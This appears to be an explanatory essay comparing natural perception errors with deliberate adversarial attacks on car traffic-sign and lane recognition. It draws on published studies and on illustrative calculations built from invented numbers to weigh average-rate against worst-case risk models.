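# Natural errors and deliberate attacks as measures of risk in vehicle perception

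## Two ways to estimate the danger of misread signs

Traffic sign recognition finds and identifies road signs in the pictures from a car's camera. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence that thirteen offer it. Some cars only show an icon on the dashboard when they recognize a sign, while others can slow down. Similar software finds traffic lights and lane markings.

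All of this software makes mistakes. When snow covers a sign or a low sun shines into the lens, the car can miss the sign and drive on. Since at least 2017, researchers have also shown that people can cause such mistakes on purpose, for instance with a printed sticker that stops the software from detecting a stop sign. Specialists disagree about how much these attacks add to the danger from accidental mistakes. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using two ways of estimating risk that can give very different answers for the same car.

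### From the camera to the brake

A car approaches a junction with a stop sign on the right. A camera behind the windscreen takes many pictures a second. A neural network, the detector, searches each picture and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label ("stop sign") and a score for how well the contents fit the label. The software drops the boxes with low scores. The detector can miss the sign or report one that is not there, and ordinary conditions cause both errors. In *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations*, a page for car owners, Honda lists signs that are faded, bent, rotated, muddy or half behind a tree, and warns that the display may show signs that do not exist.

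One bad picture rarely matters, because later steps combine many pictures. Tracking software links the detector's boxes from one picture to the next, and typically keeps a sign for up to three seconds after the detector loses it. Wang and colleagues found that many cars keep it for much longer. They parked four recent models, held up a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. In three of the four models, the software still had the sign's type and position stored after a minute, and cleared them only once the car had passed.

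This storage affects the two errors in opposite ways. The detector misses a sign altogether only if it fails at every moment when a success would have stored the sign, but a single failure is enough to show a phantom sign. Suppose the approach contains ten such moments, and the detector gets each one wrong with probability one half, independently of the others. It then misses a real sign completely about once in a thousand approaches (0.5 to the tenth power), but with the same odds of a phantom detection at each moment, it shows a phantom sign on almost every approach. Real failures are seldom independent, though. Snow can cover a sign for the whole approach, so the detector may never find the sign and have nothing to store.

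The car may also use a map. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a manual page for the Model S, describes a feature that relies mainly on cameras and becomes more accurate with recent map data. Tesla warns that even its newest maps lack some stop signs. Nissan's Juke combines map data with live camera recognition to choose the speed limit it displays. A map can supply a sign that the camera missed or, if the map is outdated, one that is no longer there.

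The Nissan then shows an icon and sounds a chime. The Tesla displays a notice and a red line at the planned stopping point, slows down, and waits at the line until the driver presses the accelerator. If no red line appears, the car will not slow for the junction, and the driver has to brake.

Lane keeping works in much the same way, from camera pictures through a neural network to the steering. But the system has to detect the lane continuously, so an error shows up as drift. At 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour), a one-degree heading error moves the car about half a metre sideways every second. A car in the middle of an ordinary motorway lane has perhaps 80 or 90 centimetres to spare on each side.

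Engineers group these steps into perception (what is around the car), localisation (where the car is), planning (which path to take) and control (steering and brakes). *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a wrong output from one neural network from a system-level failure, in which the vehicle itself behaves contrary to its requirements. Many wrong outputs never cause a system-level failure, so the share of pictures that a network misreads cannot be used as an estimate of the share of junctions that a car runs through.

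### Who is left to correct the error

Driver assistance functions warn or help a human driver, who stays responsible for the car. A robotaxi carries passengers with no human driver. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the first as "You Drive, You Monitor" and the second as "System Drives, You Ride". Between them it lists systems that drive by themselves but may ask a human to take over. In the Tesla, a driver who notices the stop sign can brake whatever the software does. That correction depends on the driver's attention, and it works less well when the car brakes suddenly for a phantom sign, where the driver behind may have the least time to react.

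A robotaxi has no driver to correct a misread sign, so it needs another check. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, says it maps stop signs, lane lines and speed limits before the first passenger trip (Waymo, 2020). The car compares live sensor data with the map and sends any change it detects to the operations centre and the rest of the fleet. If vandals steal a stop sign, it is still on the map. Lidar, which measures distance with light pulses, helps with the opposite error, in which the camera detects a stop sign where there is no real one. In an example from Waymo (2021), lidar data help to show that the apparent sign is a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus.

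Waymo's current account, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), treats the map as one more input beside cameras, lidar and radar. It also describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. However, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component that generates both the paths and signals for validating them, so the check probably shares some information with what it checks. Much depends on the camera when a temporary stop sign is put up at roadworks, because the map may have no record of the sign and lidar cannot read its lettering. Waymo gives no figures for how often each safeguard catches a misread sign.

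### Natural errors, attacks and four quantities

A natural error is an unintended perception mistake, whether caused by weather, wear, an odd scene, map data or software. An attack is a deliberate change to the scene or sensor input, intended to make a vehicle perceive or respond wrongly. A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there.

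Intent distinguishes an attack from a natural error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, likewise define an adversarial example as an input supplied by an adversary, which need not be special in itself. If a teenager covers a stop sign with band stickers and a car misses it, that is a natural error, but the same stickers put up to fool cars are an attack. The camera's pictures could be identical in the two cases, but the errors are distributed differently across places and times because the teenager was not thinking about traffic.

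Four quantities get mixed up in arguments about the danger of misread signs. The error rate is the share of encounters that go wrong, and it needs a unit because rates per picture, per sign and per mile differ. Exposure is the number of encounters. Harm per error is the damage a mistake causes, which is usually none at an empty junction. The number of attackers is how many people will try to cause an error. A laboratory result of "100% attack success" is the error rate once someone has mounted an attack, and does not measure how many people will. A detector also remains just as easy to fool after a year without attackers.

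### The average-rate model and the worst-case model

An average-rate model estimates risk from how often errors occur in ordinary driving and how much harm an average error does:

expected harm = exposure × error rate × average harm per error

A hypothetical fleet that passes a million stop signs a day and misses one in 100,000 will miss ten a day. If one miss in 500 ends in a collision, the fleet will have a collision about every fifty days. Doubling the fleet doubles the collisions, even though no car has become worse. The model's great attraction is that someone with enough road data can measure every term. However, it assumes that future errors will be distributed across junctions and times in roughly the same way as past errors.

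A worst-case model estimates risk from the most harmful outcome that an attacker with stated abilities could cause. The analyst lists the actions open to the attacker, works out the harm from each, and takes the largest. The result depends heavily on the abilities assumed. A person with a colour printer and a ladder has few options, but a person who can alter the software update for a whole fleet could cause a disaster. If the analyst leaves the abilities unstated, the worst case is always a catastrophe, so the estimate is useless. Even with a careful list, the model gives an amount of harm without a probability, and nobody can compare that with "one collision every fifty days" without some estimate of how many attackers there are.

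Machine-learning papers often report "adversarial robustness", an average that looks like a worst-case result. To measure it, researchers draw ordinary images, search for the most damaging small change to each, and count how many images then produce an error. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is an expectation over ordinary data and guarantees nothing about the worst case. If the attack works on 5% of images, an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those.

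As a compromise, terrorism analysts have tried including attackers in the average-rate formula by calculating risk as probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequence. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that these terms, unlike the frequency of tornadoes, are not fixed properties of the world. For example, an attacker might strike only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold high, waits longer and succeeds more often, so the probability of success depends on a decision that the formula leaves out. Brown and Cox propose identifying the full range of attack probabilities that fit what the defender knows, then choosing the defence whose largest expected loss over that range is smallest. This method still uses probabilities but does not try to find one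 correct value for them.

### Why a reliable lock may not be a secure one

Lock makers have to test the same product for both ordinary wear and deliberate attack. HOPPE's *BS EN 1303*, a door-hardware maker's guide to the European standard for lock cylinders, explains the eight-digit code given to each cylinder. One digit grades durability at 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 test cycles. At four turns of the key a day, 100,000 cycles would take nearly seventy years. Another digit grades attack resistance in minutes of drilling, and the lowest grade means no resistance. BSI, the British standards body, says the attack grades come from tests that simulate an attack.

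A lock cylinder could pass the seventy-year test and still be drilled open in seconds. Running more cycles would not reveal this weakness, because the durability test samples how residents use keys, not how burglars attack locks. The number of minutes a lock resists attack is meaningful only for a given tool and effort, just as a worst-case model needs the attacker's abilities to be specified.

Computer security also distinguishes random faults from deliberate attacks. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier calls a machine with random faults "Murphy's computer". In *Programming Satan’s Computer*, Anderson and Needham consider a machine that a hostile opponent causes to give wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment".

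The comparison with burglary makes the case for worst-case estimates look a little stronger than it is, because everyone agrees that burglars exist and knows what they want, while it is much less clear who gains when a car misses a stop sign.

### The dispute, and what could bear on it

One argument is that attacks add little to the risk. Signs fade, fall over and go missing, and no detector reads every intact sign correctly, so a roadworthy car must stay safe when it misreads one, as Gilmer and colleagues argue for stop signs. If the car does stay safe, an attacker who causes one more misreading achieves little. If it does not, everyday errors will probably hurt far more people than a handful of attackers could, and those attackers could knock the sign over instead of fooling the detector.

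Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed in a section of it. He wrote that in security it matters whether errors are easy to find, whether many models share them, and whether an attacker can repeat them. By this argument, natural errors in cars are survivable largely because they are scattered, and most happen when nothing is coming. An attacker can choose a junction where a lorry is coming, return the next day, and exploit a flaw shared by every car with the same software. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the safeguards that cope with scattered misreadings also cope with ones an attacker has chosen.

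No single kind of evidence covers all four quantities. Given assumptions about traffic and safeguards, a calculation can show how much an attacker would multiply the harm by choosing the time and place, but it can't confirm those assumptions. Road measurements give error rates and, when combined with crash records, a rough estimate of the harm per error. Because they sample ordinary driving, they leave out the situations an attacker would seek.

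Experiments that attack real cars show what a person with given tools can do. The most informative results are system-level ones, which measure what the car finally displays or does, and transfer tests, in which researchers design an attack on one model and try it on another that they cannot inspect. A high success rate on a researcher's own detector is much weaker evidence. Failures that hit many vehicles in a fleet at once without an attacker show that errors can be correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. These failures also give a rough idea of how serious the consequences of a simultaneous failure are, but they do not show that an outsider could cause one. Formal safety and security assessments show which of the two risk models engineers and regulators use to make decisions, but not whether that model is correct.

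Records of real interference are the only direct evidence of how many attackers there are, but they are hard to interpret. A small number of recorded cases might mean that few people want to interfere, that those people choose a simpler method, or that attempts fail unnoticed. Investigators may also have recorded successful attacks as natural errors, which is an easy mistake when the camera images look the same.

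## The argument that attacks add little when errors are common

The best-known case for giving attacks on road signs a low priority comes from Gilmer and colleagues. In 2018 they surveyed more than fifty papers on defending image classifiers and found that nearly all assumed the same rather odd attacker, who receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. Many of the papers cited security as their motive, and perhaps their most common example was a stop sign subtly altered to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues asked whether a person who wanted to cause such a crash would choose this method.

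Their answer rests on four premises:

1. No detector recognizes every stop sign, so cars will misread some signs that nobody has touched.
2. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they ought to have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Even a perfect detector cannot find a sign that is not there.
3. Designers therefore have to build cars that stay safe when the detector is wrong or the sign is missing.
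4. Anyone can knock a sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign, without knowing anything about machine learning.

Readers could easily draw three conclusions from this. The first is that attacks add few errors to those a car already has to handle. The second is that subtle attacks are pointless because crude ones work better. The third, which Gilmer and colleagues mainly argue for, is that researchers who defend classifiers against tiny changes have put their effort in the wrong place. The first conclusion goes furthest beyond the paper's text and matters most for road safety.

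### What it means to handle errors safely

The premises about imperfect detectors and missing signs are true, but they don't include error rates. A detector is imperfect whether it misses one sign in ten or one in a million. Attacks add comparatively few errors only if natural errors greatly outnumber those caused by attacks. A fleet that misses ten signs a day across a country could easily miss more than that at a single busy junction if one of its signs had an effective adversarial sticker on it.

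The argument's weak step is the phrase "have to" in the third premise, which states a requirement on designers but can easily be read as a description of cars. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post that summarizes the paper approvingly, says that "any robust self-driving car" must deal with much worse than a misread sign, such as a sign that does not exist. That is true more or less by definition, because a car that could not cope would not count as robust, but it does not show that the cars on sale are robust.

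A map, or a sensor that detects crossing traffic, helps whether a sign is missed because of a natural error or an attack. But a fleet can also avoid crashes after missing signs largely because the junctions are empty, and that offers no protection against an attacker who picks a junction where a hedge hides steady traffic until the last moment.

Human drivers usually cope with a missing stop sign, either because they slow down anyway or because the other road is clear. But a good average record does not rule out a fatal crash when another vehicle is crossing. Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove into a junction in Hillsborough County, Florida, without stopping. A loaded lorry with the right of way hit their car from the side and killed all three. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a database of American wrongful convictions, police said that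 somebody had removed the stop sign, which lay out of sight beside the road.

### Knocking the sign over

The same case supports the premise that removing a sign takes no special skill. A court convicted three people of manslaughter over the crash. They had admitted taking 19 road signs "for a rush", The Spokesman-Review reported, but denied touching the stop sign at the junction. Their case is now in the exonerations registry, so it would be wrong to assume that they took the stop sign. The thefts they did admit were easy. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), they unbolted and pulled up signs along about five miles of road in a couple of hours. The judge did not believe that they had pulled up any sign to kill someone. If a car ran a junction because someone had stolen the sign for fun, that would count as a natural error.

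Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker has reason to substitute a simpler method for a technical one. A subtle sticker on a sign takes a lot of effort and expertise, and it may not work on the software in a real car. Knocking the sign over hides it from the camera every time, in any light and from any angle.

They find the same pattern with traffic cameras. Some researchers had suggested that drivers might print licence plates that the cameras misread. But a person will check the photograph of a misread plate, while a clear spray that overexposes the plate stops the person from reading it too. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who knew of no concrete evidence that a real intruder had ever used gradients to evade intrusion detection software. Gradients are the internal quantities from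 which researchers calculate most attacks. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples. People who wanted to disable robotaxis in San Francisco used traffic cones.

An attacker's ability to substitute a crude method for a technical one is good evidence about which method they will choose, but poor evidence that the danger is small. If the crude method works at least as well and far more people can use it, the number of possible attackers goes up. A designer who accepts the argument has less reason to pay for a sticker-proof classifier and more reason to pay for a good map and sensors that detect crossing traffic.

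A sticker can also have advantages for an attacker over knocking the sign down. A missing sign misleads human drivers too, so somebody will probably report it and a road crew will put it back. A sticker that only software misreads can stay up for longer, and it might affect only one manufacturer's cars. Gilmer and colleagues concede part of this, writing that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker better deniability and a longer period of use. They do not estimate the size of this advantage, but it could be large. Suppose a crew replaces a fallen sign after one day, while a sticker that fools one car in ten stays up for thirty days. The sticker then causes three times as many misses as the fallen sign.

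Researchers have since designed attacks around these advantages. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an appearing attack, a picture that people see as a logo or street art but software reports as a particular traffic sign. The paper lists three benefits for the attacker: such pictures break no traffic rules, arouse little suspicion, and fit on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle. The legal benefit looks doubtful, since a prosecutor would presumably care about intent. The T-shirt is a real advantage over a fallen sign, which can make software miss a sign but not report one that isn't there. But a shirt with an ordinary stop sign on it might fool the camera just as well, as Gilmer and colleagues had already noticed, so the disguise's real benefit is that it arouses little suspicion.

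*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) aims more directly at deniability by imitating natural damage to signs. The researchers printed altered signs for a speed limit of 50, photographed them with a phone from various distances and angles, and found that a trained classifier misread them. Still photographs are weak evidence of how a moving car, which combines many images, would read the signs. But if such a sign did cause a crash, an investigator might well mistake the alterations for weather damage.

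The claim that subtle attacks are pointless is too strong. An attacker who wants one crash and does not mind being discovered has little reason to use stickers, but one who wants many misreadings over several weeks, or wants to avoid arrest, has some reason to consider them.

### Whether the research effort was misplaced

Gilmer and colleagues had reasons besides the stop sign for their complaint about research effort. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would need the change to be invisible, and found no compelling example. Later work had also shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors reported.

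Many defences also made the classifier worse on unaltered pictures. This makes it easier to carry out what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", in which the attacker supplies ordinary pictures and waits for the classifier to get one wrong. On the road, the higher error rate also means more missed signs when there is no attacker.

In his dissenting section of the paper, Ian Goodfellow pointed to a way of settling such trade-offs. Let *p* be the share of inputs that come from an attacker. The overall error rate is then

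(1 − p) × ordinary error rate + p × error rate under attack

In one comparison, a defended classifier beat an undefended one only if *p*, the share of inputs attacked, was at least 7.1%. For stop signs, that would mean tampering at about one in every fourteen signs that cars pass, which is far more than is plausible. However, the formula counts every error as equally harmful. If an error under attack did a hundred times as much harm as a natural one, the threshold would fall to about 0.08%, or one sign in 1,300, which would still require a lot of tampering.

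The complaint therefore seems right about defences that protect against invisible changes but cause more everyday mistakes, though it would be wrong about a defence that also reduced those mistakes. Such defences should be possible if natural errors and attacks have the same cause, and six months later Gilmer co-wrote a paper arguing that they do.

### The distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared how a classifier behaves when a picture changes at random and when an attacker chooses the change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all (224 × 224 × 3), so it can be treated as one point in a space with 150,528 dimensions. The classifier's decision boundary separates the points it labels correctly from those it labels wrongly.

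Now add Gaussian noise of size σ, which means shifting each of the numbers by its own random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Make many noisy copies and let μ be the share that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, only one component of the noise matters, the one that points straight at the boundary. That component also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, no matter how many dimensions there are. The classifier makes an error when this component is larger than the distance *d* to the boundary, so μ is the area in the tail of the curve beyond *d*. Solving for *d* gives

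d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

The noise is far longer than that, because it moves the picture in every dimension at once. Its squared length is a sum of 150,528 squares that average σ² each, so its typical length is σ × √150,528, or about 388σ. Random noise of that length causes an error one time in a hundred, while an attacker who knows the right direction can cause an error every time with a change about 167 times shorter. Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, which would be visible as grain. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the picture, each value shifts by about 0.0006, which is less than a sixth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

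Real classifiers do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on several neural networks. For each test picture, they found the noise size at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest error with a standard attack algorithm. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. In one example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest poodle error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The same picture also had an error with a different label only 0.024 away, so an attacker can sometimes find an error much closer than the formula suggests.

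They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which shows that at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error even when the boundary is not flat. The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the original clean picture. Even so, a classifier that gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong cannot keep most of the others far from any error.

### How fast attacks get harder as errors get rarer

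On this account, removing every error in noise would also remove the nearby attacks, so ordinary reliability work would take care of security. This seems to support Gilmer and colleagues, but errors become rare much faster than attacks become difficult. If a designer cuts the error rate in noise from 1% to one in a million, the distance to the nearest error grows from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. Random noise then causes errors ten thousand times less often, but an attacker needs a change only about twice as large.

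The argument that attacks add little works best for a poor detector that constantly makes mistakes, and it weakens as the detector improves. Natural errors become rare much faster than attacks become hard, so attacks could make up a growing share of the remaining danger. In an extreme case from Ford and colleagues, with very heavy noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate would have to fall below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error lay more than 5 units away, and people can hardly see changes smaller than 5 units. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes large systems with few pictures near a decision boundary as still "far from reach".

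The formula covers only faint changes across a whole picture, while a sticker makes a large change in a small area. Gaussian noise is also a poor model of a muddy or bent sign. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that adding plain Gaussian noise inside a network tends to do little to protect it against image changes that are not attacks. Whether one repair can work against both natural errors and attacks therefore has to be tested by experiment.

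### Trying to fix both at once

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the classifier during training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked pictures. Ford and colleagues compared it with training on noisy pictures. Both methods raised average accuracy across a standard set of corruptions such as noise, blur and weather, but adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog and low contrast. On small photographs with the most severe artificial fog, an ordinary classifier was right 77% of the time and an adversarially trained one 44%. With severe loss of contrast, the figures were 86% and 55%. Road cameras meet both conditions, so a carmaker that chose this defence for its average score could end up with a car that misses more signs in fog.

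*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 229 trained models. The table gives its results for one network design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Mild noise shifts each colour value at random by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and strong noise by up to 0.1. The two noise columns count only pictures that the model classified correctly without noise.

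| Training method | Right on clean pictures | Right under strong attack | Still right in mild noise | Still right in strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 61.7% |
| On random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 82.3% |
| On attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 96.6% |

Training on attacks also protected against noise, but training on noise did not protect against strong attacks. This fits the formula fairly well, since noise training removes many random errors but hardly changes the distance to the nearest one, so strong attacks still succeed.

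Zhang and colleagues say that robustness to noise generally comes "for free" with adversarial training, but the model trained on attacks gets 11 percentage points fewer clean pictures right. Multiplying the columns gives a rough share of all pictures that each model gets right in noise. Adversarial training raises this share from 58% to 81% in strong noise but lowers it from 93% to 84% in mild noise. For a camera used mostly in decent light, it is therefore a poor choice unless attacks are common or very harmful.

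The loss of accuracy from defending against attacks may have a deeper cause. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a simple model that predicts a number from many random inputs. Requiring good predictions under almost all small changes to the inputs reduces accuracy by an amount that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, but requiring them under every small change always leaves some loss. The "almost all" standard is suitable for natural errors but not for a determined attacker, who will look for the exceptions.

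A rival explanation of attacks suggests that their link to natural errors is looser than Ford and colleagues thought. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain attacks by the overlap between a network's concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so activating one partly activates others. An ordinary picture activates few concepts at once, so the overlap does little damage, but an attacker can combine many small overlaps until they change the network's answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports this account, finding that ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between concepts as networks that resist attacks.

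To test whether attacks work only because the network is weak, Stevinson and colleagues put bottlenecks of different widths in the last stage of an image classifier. Going from the narrowest bottleneck to the widest raised accuracy on clean pictures from 58% to 89%. Accuracy on pictures with blur, noise or weather effects rose from 50% to 77%, which more than halved the errors, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. This counts against the hope that attacks will gradually stop working as ordinary reliability improves. It does not refute the formula, which covers only Gaussian noise and itself predicts slow progress against attacks.

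The same experiments bear on Goodfellow's point that many models may share an error. In small artificial networks, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks arranged their concepts more similarly. Measuring each model's average error rate separately would not reveal this.

Protection also tends to be narrow. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a classifier trained against one kind of small change got 84% of pictures right under that kind, but only about 0.5% right under every one of the twelve kinds tested. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) calls adversarial training "largely attack-specific". The paper's alternative, a training sequence that imitates how human sight develops, did as well or better on most natural corruptions. For driving, *AdROD* (2026)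 reports that training detectors against attacks on the detection of people protected stop signs much less well than training them against attacks on stop signs.

A single repair seems more likely to work against both attacks and natural errors when it targets a situation that attackers and natural conditions can both produce. One version of *AdROD* tracks each object and predicts where it should appear next. If the object disappears unexpectedly, the system puts it on a watch list and tries harder to recover it. Because the disappearance itself triggers this response, the method could in principle also help when glare makes the detector lose a sign, although the researchers designed it for attacks.

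Covered signs are another such situation. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) builds on a method that masks parts of a picture and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. If the answer stays correct for all 666 ways of placing the masks, no sticker up to a stated size can change the final output on that picture. The method first failed on German road signs because the masks hid the symbol in the middle and the classifier could not recognize the rest. Training the classifier only on partly covered signs raised the share of signs with a guarantee from 4.8% to 60.0%. This training should also help the classifier recognize signs partly hidden by branches or snow, though the guarantee covers only stickers. The method cannot help when someone has removed a sign.

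## What an attacker's choices add: a worked calculation

Gilmer and Goodfellow disagreed about whether a few errors chosen by an attacker can matter more than many natural errors. A short calculation shows what the answer depends on. All its inputs are invented round numbers, so the results are not estimates of the danger on real roads.

### Natural harm and attack harm

Consider one fleet of cars over one year. The average-rate formula gives the expected number of crashes from natural errors:

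natural harm = N × p × s

where N is the number of times a car passes a stop sign, p is the share of those passes in which the car misses the sign, and s is the average number of crashes per miss. For attacks with stickers, the expected number is

attack harm = A × k × q × s*

Here A is the number of attacks, k is the number of fleet cars that pass each sticker before someone removes it, q is the share of those passes in which the attack works, and s* is the number of crashes per miss at the place the attacker chose.

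| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| N, passes | 1,000,000,000 |
| p, natural error rate | 1% |
| s, crashes per natural miss | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A, attacks | 100 |
| k, cars exposed per attack | 500 |
| q, success per pass | 50% |
| s*, crashes per miss at the chosen site | 1 in 1,000 |

This value of k could arise if 5,000 cars a day use the junction, 5% of them belong to the fleet, and the sticker stays up for two days.

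With these inputs, natural errors account for ten million misses and 10 crashes, while attacks account for 25,000 misses and 25 crashes. The attacks cause two and a half times as many crashes, but someone who counted only errors would dismiss them because they cause only 0.25% as many misses. The attacks add 24.5 crashes rather than 25, because the cars would have missed 1% of the attacked signs anyway.

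### The break-even point

The two harms are equal when A × k × q × s* = N × p × s. Rearranging gives

s*/s = (N × p) / (A × k × q) = 10,000,000 / 25,000 = 400

The right-hand side is the number of natural misses for every miss an attacker causes. Attacks do more harm than natural errors if a miss at the attacker's chosen site is more than 400 times as dangerous as an average miss. In the example it is 1,000 times as dangerous.

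It is easy to reverse the result by changing one input at a time:

| Change | Crashes from natural errors | Crashes from attacks | Break-even s*/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 25 | 400 |
| 1 attack a year instead of 100 | 10 | 0.25 | 40,000 |
| Attack works in 5% of passes instead of 50% | 10 | 2.5 | 4,000 |
| Attacker picks an average site | 10 | 0.025 | 400 |
| Natural error rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | 1 | 25 | 40 |

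With the other inputs unchanged, attacks do more harm only if there are more than 40 a year, or if they work in more than 20% of passes. In the last row, the detector gets better at its ordinary work but no better at resisting attacks. Attacks then cause 96% of the crashes instead of 71%, but the total falls from 35 to 26, so a rise in attacks' share of crashes does not mean that the overall risk has risen.

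Neither side can settle the dispute with just one of these inputs, because a very high q proves little if A is close to zero, as does a very high p if s is tiny. The number of attacks and the harm at the chosen site are the hardest inputs to determine.

### How dangerous a site an attacker can find

The harm per error varies with the scene. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) gives the example of a car that fails to detect another vehicle. If their paths never meet, the failure has no effect, and an alarm from a monitor would only be a hindrance. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which tries to predict the average time between vehicle failures, finds that researchers had not sufficiently studied how perception errors relate to collisions. So even s, the ordinary average harm per error, is uncertain.

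The average limits how common very dangerous sites can be. If a miss causes a crash one time in a million on average, then at most one natural miss in a thousand can happen where the odds of a crash are one in a thousand, or the average would be higher. The attacker in the example therefore has to choose from the worst 0.1% of places and times. A local who knows a blind junction on a lorry route could probably do that, but someone picking a junction at random almost certainly would not.

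A crash may also end an attack, because the police who respond may find the sticker. If every sticker is removed after its first crash, no attack can cause more than one crash. This limit makes little difference in the main example, where each attack causes a quarter of a crash on average, and the total falls only from 25 to about 22. It matters much more if there is only one attack a year. That attack would have to cause ten crashes at the same junction to match the natural errors, and someone would surely close the junction before then. With the limit, fewer than ten attacks a year can't cause as many crashes as the natural errors do, however well the attackers choose. They could still kill more people if an attacker waited for a coach, and the limit no longer applies if investigators mistake the first crash for a natural error and leave the sticker up.

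### Failures that happen together

The calculation so far adds up separate misses. Goodfellow also worried that many cars could share the same error. This needs separate treatment because an average cannot show whether errors are shared.

Suppose that n cars each fail with probability p, and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. If ρ is 0, one car's failure gives no information about another's. If ρ is 1, either all of them fail or none do. The mean number of failures is np whatever the correlation, but the variance, which measures the spread around the mean, is

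variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula follows from adding up the cars. Each car contributes p(1 − p) on its own account, and each of its n − 1 links with other cars contributes a further ρp(1 − p). The standard deviation is the square root of the total. For 1,000 cars and a failure rate of 1%:

| Correlation ρ | Mean failures | Standard deviation | Mean of (failures squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
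| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 1,099 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 10,000 |

In the first row, nearly every day has between 4 and 16 failures. In the last row, 99 days out of 100 have none and the other day has 1,000. If each failure does the same harm regardless of the others, the expected harm is the same in all three rows. Correlation raises the expected harm only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If harm grew with the square of that number, as in the last column, the expected harm would be about 91 times as large with full correlation as with none.

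Blocked streets are a case where harm does grow faster. In 2019, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated an attack that stops many cars at the same moment and leaves them standing in the road. One stopped car on a two-lane road is a nuisance, because the traffic can go round it. Two stopped cars block the road if they are in different lanes and less than about 14 metres apart, which leaves no room to weave between them. With m stopped cars in each lane there are m² pairs that could do this, so

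probability of a blocked road = 1 − [1 − (g/L)(2 − g/L)]^(m²)

where g is the 14-metre gap and L is the length of the road. The product (g/L)(2 − g/L) is the chance that two cars at random positions are less than g apart. On a one-kilometre road it is 2.8%. One stopped car in each lane therefore blocks the road 2.8% of the time, three in each lane block it 22% of the time, and six block it 64% of the time. The formula closely matched both the simulations and recordings of how real American drivers space themselves.

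Correlation can make a blocked road more likely even when the average number of stopped cars stays the same. Suppose that on an average day 0.06 cars are standing in each lane. If they stop independently, they block the road on about one day in 10,000. If instead six cars stop in each lane on one day in 100, and none on the other days, the road is blocked about 64 times as often.

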